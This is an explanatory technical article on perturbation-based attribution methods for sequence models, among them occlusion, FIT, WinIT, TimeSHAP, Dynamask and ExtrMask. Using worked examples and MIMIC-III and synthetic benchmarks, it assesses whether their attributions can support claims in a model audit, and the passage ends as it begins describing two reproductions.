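# Can perturbation-based attributions of sequence models be trusted in an audit?

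## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to earlier inputs by perturbing them?

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. The analyst changes some of the inputs, runs the model again, and takes the change in output as a measure of how much the prediction depended on those inputs. The simplest form requires only the ability to run the model, so it can be used by outsiders such as a regulator, or a hospital that has bought a risk score and wants to know what the score depends on.

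A sequence model predicts from inputs ordered in time, such as hourly readings from a patient or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text. For numerical series, the input is a grid x with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each measured quantity, or feature, such as heart rate. The entry x(t, d) is the value of feature d at step t. The model is a function f that turns this grid into an output. A model of hospital mortality may return one probability after the last row, while a monitoring model may return a new prediction at every step from the rows received so far.

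An attribution is a second grid of the same shape, in which each cell holds a score for how much one given prediction depends on that input at that time. Because the scores describe the model, a doctor may find correct scores odd or wrong ones convincing. An audit needs faithful explanations, which identify the inputs the model actually relied on. In *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven text datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) distinguish this faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation agreeable.

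*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of inputs. It traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they measure (its prediction or its error), and how they turn the results into a score for each input. Some remove inputs one at a time, some average over many combinations, and some search for a single best subset.

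### The mask and the replacement

Most models cannot accept a grid with a hole in it. Something has to stand where the removed reading stood, and this substitute is the replacement, r. A mask, m, is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that settles how much of each original reading survives. In every cell,

perturbed input = m·x + (1 − m)·r

Suppose a heart rate reading is 120 and its replacement is 80. A mask value of 1 leaves the reading at 120, a value of 0 replaces it with 80, and a value of 0.25 gives 90. Fractional values are used mainly because they let the output vary smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can adjust the mask in small steps.

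The mask then also serves as the attribution. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the input matters and a value near 0 as a sign that it does not. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, keeps this convention but calls it unintuitive, because 0 is the value that masks. He also notes that such scores are limited because they have a size but no direction, so one cannot tell from a high value whether the reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

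The formula does not specify r, and much depends on that choice. For images, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) tried an average colour, random noise and a blur in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The blur fits the formula only loosely, because the mask sets the width of the blur instead of mixing two values. Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, takes r from neighbouring time steps, and Enguehard trains a neural network to produce it.

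### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi also described two ways of finding a mask, which they call games. Write f_c for the model's score for the outcome under study, c. In the deletion game the analyst looks for the smallest set of inputs whose replacement makes that score collapse:

minimise λ·Σ(1 − m) + f_c(perturbed input)

The sum counts how much the mask replaces, and λ is a price per replaced input that the analyst sets. In the preservation game the analyst looks for the smallest set of inputs that keeps the score up when everything else is replaced:

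minimise λ·Σm − f_c(perturbed input)

Later versions replace the raw score with a measure of distance between the original and perturbed predictions, but they still trade off the size of the mask against its effect on the prediction. Deletion masks are easy to misread because their zeros mark the important inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar perturb with 1 − m in their deletion variant, so important inputs have mask values near 1 in both the deletion and preservation games.

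The deletion and preservation games can give different attributions. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gives sparser attributions on images, because destroying the evidence for an object takes fewer pixels than preserving it. In time series, it is easy to construct a case where preservation gives the sparser attribution.

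### Two equal readings

Suppose a series has one feature and four steps, with readings 3, 8, 5 and 8. The model outputs the larger of the readings at steps 2 and 4 and ignores the other two. Perturbing a reading replaces it with 0.

| Steps replaced | Input to the model | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 8, 5, 8 | 8 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 8, 0, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 5, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 8, 5, 0 | 8 | 0 |
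| 2 and 4 | 3, 0, 5, 0 | 0 | 8 |

The output depends entirely on steps 2 and 4, and either one is enough to produce it. An analyst who removes one reading at a time therefore sees no change in the output and gives all four steps a score of zero.

In the preservation game with λ = 1, the objective to be minimised is 2 − 8 = −6 when the mask keeps both readings and 1 − 8 = −7 when it keeps either one alone, so the best mask keeps one reading and drops the other. Keeping only step 2 and keeping only step 4 give the same value, so the choice between them depends on the optimisation's starting values or how the software breaks ties, not on the model. Fong and Vedaldi accurately describe the result of this game as a minimal subset of sufficient evidence, and such a subset excludes duplicates.

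The deletion game handles the pair better. The total it minimizes is 8 when nothing is replaced, 1 + 8 = 9 when one reading is replaced, and 2 + 0 = 2 when both are, so the best mask replaces both. But this result depends on λ. At λ = 5, replacing both gives a total of 10, more than the 8 from leaving the series alone, so the deletion game returns no important inputs, while the preservation game still returns one.

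The result also depends on the replacement value r. If r were 6, roughly the average of the series, replacing both readings would lower the output by only 2. If r were 10, replacing step 2 alone would raise the output to 10, and the one-at-a-time test would detect an effect that it missed before.

Real measurements contain a lot of this redundancy, though rarely in such a pure form. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) caution in *What went wrong and when?* that when observations are correlated in time, removing a single measurement does not eliminate its effect. If a heart rate of 120 at noon is removed, the reading at one o'clock still carries some of the same information.

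### How researchers score an attribution

Where nobody knows which inputs truly matter, researchers perturb again and watch the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues defined the two most common measures. Let c now be the class that the model predicts:

comprehensiveness = f_c(x) − f_c(x without the top-ranked inputs)

sufficiency = f_c(x) − f_c(the top-ranked inputs alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the inputs that matter should weaken the prediction. It also has low sufficiency, because those inputs should be enough to support the prediction by themselves. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a large value means that the selected inputs were insufficient. Values can also be negative; a negative comprehensiveness, for example, means that the model grew more confident after losing the inputs that supposedly drove its prediction. Both measures require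 choosing how many inputs count as top-ranked, and DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

In the four-step example, the same subtraction works on the raw output. Selecting only step 2, the answer to the preservation game, gives a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, but a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as selecting an irrelevant step. Selecting steps 2 and 4, the answer to the deletion game, gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 8, so both scores are good.

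DeYoung and colleagues designed these measures for text, where the scorer can delete words. In a grid of readings, the scorer has to choose a replacement value, as the person who made the mask did. Enguehard scores his attributions twice, replacing readings once with each feature's average over the patient's 48 hours and once with zero.

When we know which cells truly matter, as in artificial data, we can compare the mask with them directly. A threshold τ between 0 and 1 selects every cell whose mask value is at least τ. Precision is the share of selected cells that truly matter, and recall is the share of truly important cells that are selected. Crabbé and van der Schaar vary τ from 0 to 1 and compute the area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR). If steps 2 and 4 are the ones that matter, the preservation mask (0, 1, 0, 0) has an AUP of 1 and an AUR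 of 0.5.

The definition implies that AUR is the average mask value over the truly important cells. A mask of (0, 0.3, 0, 0.3) ranks the four steps perfectly and still has an AUR of 0.3. (Its precision is undefined above 0.3, where the threshold selects nothing.) A method can therefore raise its AUR by giving scores closer to 1 as well as by finding the right cells. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, which used a simple formula in place of a trained model, every method had an AUP of 0.99 or 1.00, but Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58 and plain one-at-a-time occlusion had 0.14. They conclude that Dynamask identifies a much larger portion of the important inputs. Part of the gap in AUR must come from scale, because they push Dynamask's values towards 0 and 1 during the optimisation, whereas they rescale the other methods' scores linearly so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest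 becomes 1.

### Two testbeds

Much research on time-series attribution relies on the same two datasets. Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced both as tests of attribution. Crabbé and van der Schaar, and later Enguehard, reused them with small changes.

The artificial dataset comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between states the observer can't see. This one has two states and generates three features at each of 200 time steps. The current state determines the features' averages: 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5 in the first state, and −0.1, −0.4 and −1.5 in the second. The variance is always 0.8. Each step also has a label, 0 or 1. In the first state, the probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), where x₂ is the current value of feature 2. In the second state, the formula uses feature 3 instead. Feature 1 never enters the formula. When the features are at their average values, the probability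 of a 1 is about 83 percent in the first state and 18 percent in the second.

Crabbé and van der Schaar generate 1,000 such series and use 800 to train a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which processes a series step by step and carries forward a running summary. Because they wrote the rule for the labels, they know which cell produced each label. These cells make up 200 of the 600 in a series. They count all 200 as the ground truth, whereas Tonekaboni and colleagues counted only the moments when the state changes. The proper ground truth is still disputed.

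The two papers print a transition matrix whose rows are both (0.1, 0.9). Taken literally, this makes the next state independent of the current one and puts the series in the second state nine steps out of ten. Tonekaboni and colleagues also describe transition probabilities that vary with time, which a fixed matrix cannot express. Anyone rebuilding the testbed should therefore check the code as well as the text.

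The other testbed uses MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The task is to predict from 48 hours of data whether a patient will die. Tonekaboni and colleagues selected 22,988 adult admissions and averaged the measurements within each hour. The inputs include vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values such as lactate and sodium, and fixed facts such as age, gender and ethnicity. Crabbé and van der Schaar's version has 31 features, so a single prediction has 48 × 31 = 1,488 cells to explain. The original mortality model reached an AUC of 0.79, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor 79 percent of the time.

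Nobody knows which of the 1,488 cells such a model uses, so every test on MIMIC-III replaces some cells and measures how the prediction changes. Preparing the data also introduces the redundancy seen in the four-step example. Laboratories do not measure lactate every hour, so Tonekaboni and colleagues repeat the last value until a new one arrives. One blood test can therefore fill many consecutive cells with the same number.

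### What an auditor may want to claim

Suppose an auditor has to report on such a mortality model at a hospital. The auditor may want to say that the model used a certain input for a given prediction, meaning that some change to that input alters the output when the other inputs are held fixed or replaced in a stated way. One convincing demonstration is enough to establish this. When Enguehard masks the last 12 hourly measurements of the patients his model expects to die, every one of those predictions flips. This shows that the model used that block of measurements, but not which readings within it the model used.

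The auditor may instead want to say that the model did not use an input, such as ethnicity. This is a much broader claim, because it covers every change to the input, alone and in combination with changes to other inputs. If the report is about the model rather than one patient, it also covers every patient. A low score is not enough to support it. In the table above, step 4 scores zero when the analyst removes readings one at a time, and it may score zero in a preservation mask, yet the model uses it.

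The remaining claim is that the model's reliance on its inputs has changed. For example, after retraining or a year of new patients, the auditor may want to report that the model relies more on laboratory values than it did before. This comparison of two attributions is sound only if they would have matched had the model stayed the same. When two readings are equal, the attributions may not match, because one run of the preservation game can keep step 2 and the next run step 4. A report based on that difference would describe a shift in reliance when the model had not changed.

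## How do methods with a fixed or sampled replacement work?

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. The analyst replaces one reading with a constant b, runs the model again and records how far the output moves:

score(t, d) = |f(x) − f(x with b in place of x(t, d))|

This takes one extra run per cell, or 1,488 runs for one MIMIC-III patient. Common choices for b are zero and the feature's average, which are the same when the analyst has standardised the data so that each feature averages zero. Every score is a comparison with b. If b is the average heart rate, a patient with an average heart rate gets a score of about zero for it, even if a normal heart rate raises the model's predicted chance of survival.

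Some versions draw the replacement at random. Tonekaboni and colleagues call a version that draws from a uniform distribution "feature occlusion", so "occlusion" may refer to different procedures in different papers. They also introduce augmented occlusion, which draws from the values that the same feature takes elsewhere in the data. Each replacement is then a value that occurs in the data, but it may not fit the surrounding readings. For example, a heart rate of 62 from another patient can land between readings of 119 and 121.

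They tested augmented and uniform occlusion on three artificial series of 80 steps with random spikes. The label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of the series and stays there, so only one of the 240 cells explains the switch. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect. Augmented occlusion reached 0.93 and uniform occlusion 0.89. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, reran the test and found 0.94 for augmented occlusion but only 0.19 for uniform occlusion, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across five splits of the data. An auditor who ran uniform occlusion once could therefore have got either a good attribution or a worthless one.

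### FIT and the shift in a prediction

Neither kind of occlusion takes the patient's history into account when it picks a replacement. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), the method that Tonekaboni and colleagues propose, does. It relies on a generator, a neural network that learns from the data which readings are plausible at step t given everything before t. FIT is meant for models that issue a new prediction at every step, and it scores a set S of features at step t by how well they account for the latest change in the prediction:

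I(S, t) = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) − KL(p_t ‖ p_S)

Here p_t is the model's predicted distribution given all readings up to step t, and p_{t−1} is its prediction one step earlier. p_S is its prediction given the full past but only the readings in S at step t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), measures how badly Q approximates P and is zero when the two are identical. The formula therefore takes the size of the shift from p_{t−1} to p_t and subtracts the part that S leaves unexplained.

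To estimate p_S, the analyst fixes the readings in S at their true values, has the generator draw several sets of values for the remaining features, runs the model on each set and averages the predictions. The generator represents correlations between features, so if high heart rates and low blood pressures go together in the data, most of the blood pressures it draws for a patient with a high heart rate will be low.

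Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 20 to 60 percent when a new hour of readings arrives. With natural logarithms, the shift is 0.38. If the heart rate alone would raise the risk to 50 percent, the unexplained part is 0.02 and the heart rate scores 0.36. If the temperature alone would lower the risk to 10 percent, the unexplained part is 0.75 and the temperature scores −0.37, because it moves the prediction away from 60 percent.

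FIT keeps the reading under study and replaces the other readings from that hour, the reverse of occlusion. Two readings that arrive together and provide the same evidence can therefore both score highly under FIT, whereas occlusion would give both zero.

FIT's formula can also give a low score to a reading that sustains a prediction. The divergence it subtracts from the shift is never negative, so no score can exceed the shift, and when the prediction doesn't change, no reading can score above zero. If a high lactate value raises the predicted risk to 60 percent at noon and further high values hold it there all afternoon, only the noon value can score above zero. This suits the two-state series, where Tonekaboni and colleagues mark only the moments of state change as important. FIT reached an AUPRC of 0.17 there, against 0.02 to 0.03 for the two kinds of occlusion. Such scores are less useful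 to an auditor, because the readings that sustain a prediction matter as much to a patient as the ones that first moved it.

### Delayed effects

FIT relates each reading only to the prediction made at the same step, which matters when a reading has a delayed effect. When Leung and colleagues changed the spike test so that the label switches two steps after the spike, FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.80 to 0.002, and augmented occlusion's fell from 0.94 to 0.005.

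Their own method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), follows a reading's effect through later predictions. Because neighbouring readings share information, WinIT removes whole stretches of a feature instead of single readings. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at step b when the analyst removes the feature from step a through step b. The importance of the single reading at step a for that prediction is

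I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

When b = a, nothing is subtracted. The final score averages I(a, b) over a window of N predictions that starts at step a. On the delayed spikes, WinIT reached an AUPRC of 0.996. Its performance improved as N rose to 3, which is enough to cover the two-step delay, and then levelled off. On real data nobody knows the delay in advance, and Leung and colleagues list the choice of window as a limitation.

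When two readings duplicate each other, WinIT's subtraction can assign their whole effect to the earlier one. For example, a model might receive the four-step series 3, 8, 5, 8 and output the larger of the readings at steps 2 and 4. With 0 as the replacement, i(1, 4) and i(2, 4) are both 8 for the output after the last step, while i(3, 4) and i(4, 4) are both 0. Step 2 therefore receives 8 − 0 = 8 and step 4 receives 0, even though the model treats the two readings alike.

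WinIT also uses a generator. Unlike FIT, it draws the missing stretch of a feature only from the readings before step a and leaves the other features at their true values throughout the stretch. A heart rate drawn for the afternoon therefore does not depend on that afternoon's blood pressure, and the two may be inconsistent.

### TimeSHAP and old events

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, treat duplicates more evenly. The analyst starts with every input replaced, restores the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. In the four-step series, whichever of steps 2 and 4 is restored first raises the output by 8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 4. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real series and the fully replaced one.

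*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to a model that detects bank-account takeovers from a client's logins, transactions and changes of settings. It replaces inputs with their average values in the training data. The analyst can replace one feature across the whole history, all features of one event, or one feature of one event.

The difficulty is the number of combinations, which doubles with every event. The median history had about 139 events. Bento and colleagues sampled up to 32,000 combinations, which they put at 10⁻³⁶ percent of the total for such a history, and fitted a weighted linear model to the results to estimate the Shapley values. Their remedy is to treat old events as one block. They split the history into an old part and a recent part and compute the old part's exact Shapley value, which takes only four runs of the model:

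w_old = ½[f(old only) − f(neither)] + ½[f(both) − f(recent only)]

The split begins just before the latest event and moves back one event at a time. The search stops as soon as the absolute value of w_old falls below a tolerance η, and everything before the split then counts as a single input. With η = 0.025, the median history shrank from 139 inputs to 14, and the share of histories short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10 to 58 percent.

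Grouping also made the scores more stable, but they still varied widely between runs. Over ten runs on the same predictions, the standard deviation was 1.71 times the average score without grouping and 0.98 times with it. A difference of that size between two models may be sampling noise, so an auditor would need repeated runs before reporting that reliance had changed. Grouping can also hide events whose effects cancel out, because the tolerance measures the block's net effect. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the block's value can be close to zero and both events disappear from the explanation.

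When attributing a prediction to single cells, TimeSHAP keeps a cell separate only if it combines an important event with an important feature, and it groups the rest. With 60 events and 10 features, of which 2 events and 3 features are important, this reduces 600 cells to 13 groups. The grouping assumes that important cells belong to important events and important features. TimeSHAP explains one prediction at a time, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to a model's predictions at every step.

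In the fraud model, the client's age was among the most important features by attribution. A separate bias audit then found a disparity in false positives for older clients, confirming the lead from the attribution. Two other features scored exactly zero in every history. Bento and colleagues found in the raw data that each of these features had the same value throughout, so replacing it with its average had changed nothing. Those zeros gave no information about how the model would respond if the features varied.

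### From image masks to time series

The methods above compute scores from perturbations that the analyst sets in advance. Fong and Vedaldi instead use gradient descent to find the mask, so the search accounts for the joint effect of removing many parts of an image at once. This requires more access than occlusion, because the analyst needs the gradient of the model's output as well as the output itself.

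The search can also produce a mask that lowers an object's score without covering the object, because neural networks respond erratically to some unnatural patterns and a mask can create them. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask created swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole that it should have removed. Constant colours and noise produced such artefacts more easily than blur did.

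To make artefacts harder to produce, they keep the mask coarse and smooth. They learn it on a 28 by 28 grid, enlarge it eightfold, penalise differences between neighbouring cells, and shift it at random by a few pixels during the search so that it can't depend on exact positions. These measures also build in the assumption that important regions are smooth.

Masks found with different penalty weights λ are hard to compare, so in 2019 Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi instead fixed the mask's area (the share of the image it may keep) and searched for the best mask of that size. Crabbé and van der Schaar adopted this area constraint for Dynamask.

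### How Dynamask works

Dynamask's replacements come from the same feature at nearby times, and Crabbé and van der Schaar define three of them.

| Operator | What a fully masked reading becomes |
|---|---|
| Temporal blur | A weighted average over the series, with weights exp(−(t − t′)²/2σ²) that fade with distance in time |
| Moving average | The plain average of the readings from W steps before to W steps after |
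| Past-only average | The plain average of the current reading and the W before it |

The blur has width σ = σ_max(1 − m). The two plain averages serve as r in the usual formula. The past-only version is for forecasting, where later values are not yet available.

All three averages include the reading they replace. With σ_max = 1, the setting in the experiments on artificial data, a fully masked reading still has a weight of about 40 percent in its own replacement. A spike of 10 in a series of zeros becomes 4, and the cells on either side become 2.4 if the mask covers them too. The moving average with W = 3 gives the reading a weight of one seventh. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a local average that leaves out the reading itself. The method also works without gradients. It builds masks from strips of consecutive steps and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines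 and alters the best masks over many rounds.

To find a mask for a given area a, Dynamask minimises

L_error + λ_a·L_area + λ_c·L_smooth

The error term compares the model's predictions for the original and perturbed series. It is the squared difference for numerical outputs and the cross-entropy, −Σ f(x) log f(perturbed input), for class probabilities. The smoothness term sums the changes |m(t+1, d) − m(t, d)| to discourage masks that fluctuate from one time step to the next. The analyst can turn this term off by setting λ_c to zero.

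The area term is the squared distance between the mask values, sorted in ascending order, and a list of zeros followed by ones, where *a* is the fraction of ones. For four cells and *a* = 0.5, the sorted values 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 are compared with 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15. The term controls how many cells the mask keeps and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

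The search starts with 0.5 in every cell and typically takes 1,000 gradient steps. The weight λ_a starts small and grows, typically by a factor of 1,000. Early on, the error term dominates and the values of influential cells rise. Later, the area term forces each remaining value toward 0 or 1.

The analyst seldom knows the right area, so Dynamask repeats the search for a range of areas and keeps the smallest mask whose error stays below a threshold ε. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an extremal mask. Read literally, the threshold they print for the two-state series would reject every mask. They set ε to 0.9 times the error of a mask made entirely of ones. That mask leaves the series unchanged, and cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions for the original and masked series are identical, so no mask can have an error below ε.

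The choice of operator changes the result somewhat. On the two-state series, masks from any two of the three operators agreed on 80 to 85 percent of cells. About a third of the cells matter in that series, and two unrelated masks that each kept a third would agree on 56 percent.

### The white-box experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran one test on a formula instead of a trained model. The input has 50 features and 50 time steps. The formula outputs the sum of the squares of certain features at certain steps, and zero at all other steps. In the "rare feature" version, it uses 5 features over half of the steps. In the "rare time" version, it uses half of the features over 5 consecutive steps. In both versions, 125 of the 2,500 input values affect the output. They repeated each version ten times.

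| Method | AUP, rare feature | AUR, rare feature | AUP, rare time | AUR, rare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Feature permutation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Feature permutation swaps values between series, and integrated gradients adds up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline to the input. The linear rescaling of the other methods' scores can account for almost all of their low recall. When the output is a sum of squares over 125 cells, occlusion with zero as the replacement gives each of those cells a score of x² and every other cell 0, so it ranks the cells perfectly. Rescaling then divides all the scores by the largest. Among 125 values from a bell curve, the largest square is typically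 seven or eight times the average one, so the average rescaled score, which is the AUR, is about 0.13. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also equal x² here when the baseline is zero, which would explain why three methods share an AUR of 0.14.

Dynamask itself misses many of the cells that the formula uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar report a mask entropy, −Σ[m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)], which is 0.69 for one cell at 0.5 and 0 for a cell at 0 or 1. The total over the 125 cells of the rare-feature version averages 0.7, so nearly every mask value is close to 0 or 1. An AUR of 0.58 therefore means that Dynamask kept roughly three in five of the cells that the formula uses and dropped the rest. Dropping a cell has little effect on the output when its blurred value happens to be close to the reading.

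The settings also helped Dynamask's precision. It tried mask areas from 0.1 to 5 percent of the grid and kept the mask with the lowest error, and exactly 5 percent of the cells matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the limit by observing that the error levels off near that point. But a mask that had to fill 10 percent of the grid could not have had a precision above one half, and an auditor with a real model has no such limit to guide the choice of area. The series also favoured Dynamask, because successive readings had a correlation of only about 0.29 and so shared little information.

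Lu and colleagues later repeated the comparison and obtained 0.14 and 0.13 for occlusion. They also reported AURs of 0.27 and 0.39 for FIT, although Crabbé and van der Schaar had excluded FIT as unsuited to a white-box regressor. FIT's formula needs a predicted distribution, so someone must have adapted it.

The experiment shows that Dynamask's search can separate relevant cells from irrelevant ones among 2,500 candidates and return a mask that is easy to read. It gives little reason to think Dynamask finds more of the relevant cells than occlusion does.

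### Where a local average misleads

A local average works well as a replacement when a feature is mostly steady and the model responds to brief departures from its usual level. Replacing a sudden drop in blood pressure with the average of the surrounding hours removes most of the drop and leaves a believable record. When the series has a different shape, the replacement may remove almost nothing.

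On a steady upward trend, the average of the readings on both sides of a point equals the reading at that point, so replacing the reading with that average changes nothing, even if the model depends on the level. The past-only average with W = 6 does a little better because it replaces each reading with the lower value from three hours earlier.

Cycles cause trouble in several ways. A moving average over n = 2W + 1 readings multiplies the height of a wave of period P by

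sin(πn/P) / (n·sin(π/P))

In hourly data with a daily cycle, P = 24. Replacement with W = 3 keeps 87 percent of the cycle's amplitude, and the blur with σ_max = 1 keeps 97 percent. If a model relies on whether the heart rate falls at night, it receives nearly the whole rhythm even when every cell is masked. The preservation game can therefore mask the heart-rate readings with little change in the model's output, which makes them look unimportant.

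If the period is 7 steps, the same moving average flattens the cycle completely. If the period is 5, it multiplies the cycle by −0.23, which turns peaks into shallow dips. Changing the sampling interval or W can therefore change the attribution even though the model stays the same. Enguehard's ExtrMask trains a neural network to learn the replacement, so the user doesn't have to choose a window.

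Features that stay constant are the extreme case. In the MIMIC-III experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar used the moving average with W = 48, which covers the patient's whole record, so the replacement is in effect the patient's own average. If a single lactate result is carried forward from admission through the whole stay, that average equals the original value, as it does for age, gender and ethnicity. With this replacement, Dynamask therefore cannot detect the model's reliance on ethnicity, however strong it is. Augmented occlusion can detect it when applied to all 48 hours at once, because it takes the replacement from other patients.

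## What changes when the replacement is learned as well?

Enguehard objects to fixed local averages because of how they treat spikes that recur at regular intervals. Suppose a patient's glucose peaks after every meal. A moving average over seven hourly readings reduces a peak of 10 above the baseline to about 1.4, so the record looks as if the patient skipped a meal. If the model's output shifts in response, the mask has to keep the peak, and the attribution marks it as important. Enguehard considers this a mistake, because the peak can be predicted from the others and is therefore uninformative. A better replacement would use the distant peaks to restore an ordinary one, which an average over neighbouring hours cannot do.

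Whether the mark is a mistake depends on what the analyst wants to know. The peak may add no information beyond what the rest of the series contains, but the model does respond when it disappears, and an auditor may well want to know that. Replacing the peak with an ordinary one tests only whether this peak differed from the usual one in a way that affected the model's output.

### How ExtrMask works

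Enguehard's method, ExtrMask, replaces the fixed average with the output of a recurrent neural network, NN, which reads the whole series and returns a grid of the same shape:

perturbed input = m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x)

Every example has its own mask, with a separate adjustable number for each cell. At each round of the search, the network produces its replacements, the formula mixes them with the original readings, and the model under study makes a prediction from the mixture. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask and the network's weights together, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

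λ1·|m| + λ2·|NN(x)| + L(f(x), f(perturbed input))

Here |·| sums absolute values over all cells, and L measures the distance between the original and perturbed predictions, for example by cross-entropy. This is a preservation game, in which the first term penalizes every reading that the mask keeps and the last term penalizes any change in the prediction. Dynamask searches for the best mask of a given area, whereas here the analyst chooses λ1, which determines how much the mask keeps.

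The middle term is there because the network takes as input the readings it is supposed to replace. If λ2 were zero, the network could copy the series, and the mask could fall to zero everywhere without changing the prediction.

Enguehard rejects a simpler design in which the network produces the whole perturbed series without a mask. That design can point to the wrong step. Suppose the model outputs the larger of the readings at steps 2 and 4, and the series is 3, 8, 5, 2, so the output of 8 comes from step 2. A network that looks for a small series with the same output could return either 0, 8, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0, 8. Both have the same total size and give the same prediction, but the second points to step 4, where the patient's reading was only 2. With a mask, the perturbed series always keeps the original reading wherever the mask is 1.

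ExtrMask could still produce the false answer by setting the whole mask to zero and having the network put an 8 at step 4. The penalty for this would be 8·λ2, compared with λ1 for keeping the real 8 at step 2, so the relative sizes of λ1 and λ2 determine which solution has the lower penalty.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for the recurring spike. A learned replacement that restores a spike of height 10 adds 10·λ2 to the loss, while a mask that keeps the spike adds λ1. If λ1 and λ2 are equal, keeping the spike adds a tenth as much, so the attribution marks it as important. ExtrMask behaves as Enguehard's example requires only if λ1 is more than ten times λ2.

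Learning the replacement also doesn't determine which of two duplicate readings to keep. When the readings at steps 2 and 4 are both 8, ExtrMask can keep either one for the same penalty of λ1, with zeros everywhere else, so the choice remains arbitrary.

### The deletion version

Enguehard also trained ExtrMask on the deletion game, in which the mask and the network are trained to change the prediction as much as possible while replacing few readings. On the two-state series, the area under the precision curve (AUP) was 0.346, compared with 0.885 for the preservation version. A mask that picked cells at random would score about 0.33, the share of cells that matter.

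A likely explanation is that the deletion game gives the network the wrong incentive. With a fixed replacement, a large change in the output means that the prediction depended on the original reading. A learned replacement can cause a large change by introducing new evidence. In the example with readings 3, 8, 5, 8, replacing step 2 with 100 raises the output to 100. The two-state series gives the network many chances to do this, because a trained model has to infer the current state from the readings. An extreme value in a feature that is irrelevant at that moment might lead the model to infer that the state has changed. The resulting mask would show where a replacement can easily change the output, rather than which readings the prediction depends on.

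### How much does learning the replacement add?

Enguehard tested his central claim in the preservation game on MIMIC-III by training a second set of masks with zeros in place of the network. He then removed the top 20 percent of cells in each patient's record, about 298 of 1,488, and counted how often the model kept its original prediction, with a lower count being better.

| Masks | Accuracy after zeroing the top 20% |
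|---|---|
| Best rival method | 0.968 |
| ExtrMask with zero replacement | 0.951 |
| ExtrMask with learned replacement | 0.943 |

Removing the cells selected by the rival changes 3.2 percent of predictions, compared with 4.9 percent for the zero-trained masks and 5.7 percent for the full method. About two-thirds of the full method's advantage over the rival therefore remains without a learned replacement. When the scorer replaces cells with each feature's average over time, the two versions of ExtrMask perform equally well.

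The remaining difference of 0.008 is small, since the standard deviation over five runs is 0.007 in a later comparison that reports the same 0.943 for ExtrMask. One of the ablation tables also seems to have the column headings for cross-entropy and comprehensiveness swapped, so the accuracy figures are the safest to rely on.

Most of the gain must come from how ExtrMask searches for a mask, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the search is responsible. In their clinical experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar used the deletion variant of Dynamask, constrained the mask's area and replaced readings with an average over the patient's whole record. Zero-trained ExtrMask uses the preservation variant, applies a penalty per cell and replaces readings with zeros. Training with zeros also matches scoring with zeros, which may help in one test and not in the other. An experiment would have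 to change these factors one at a time to separate their effects.

### Two reproductions

Two teams tried to reproduce ExtrMask in 2024, and both got numbers that differed from the published ones. *On the Reproducibility of: "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* (Bant, Divák and colleagues, 2024) found notable discrepancies in many experiments, but ExtrMask still consistently beat every baseline and performed robustly on a weather dataset that Enguehard had not used.

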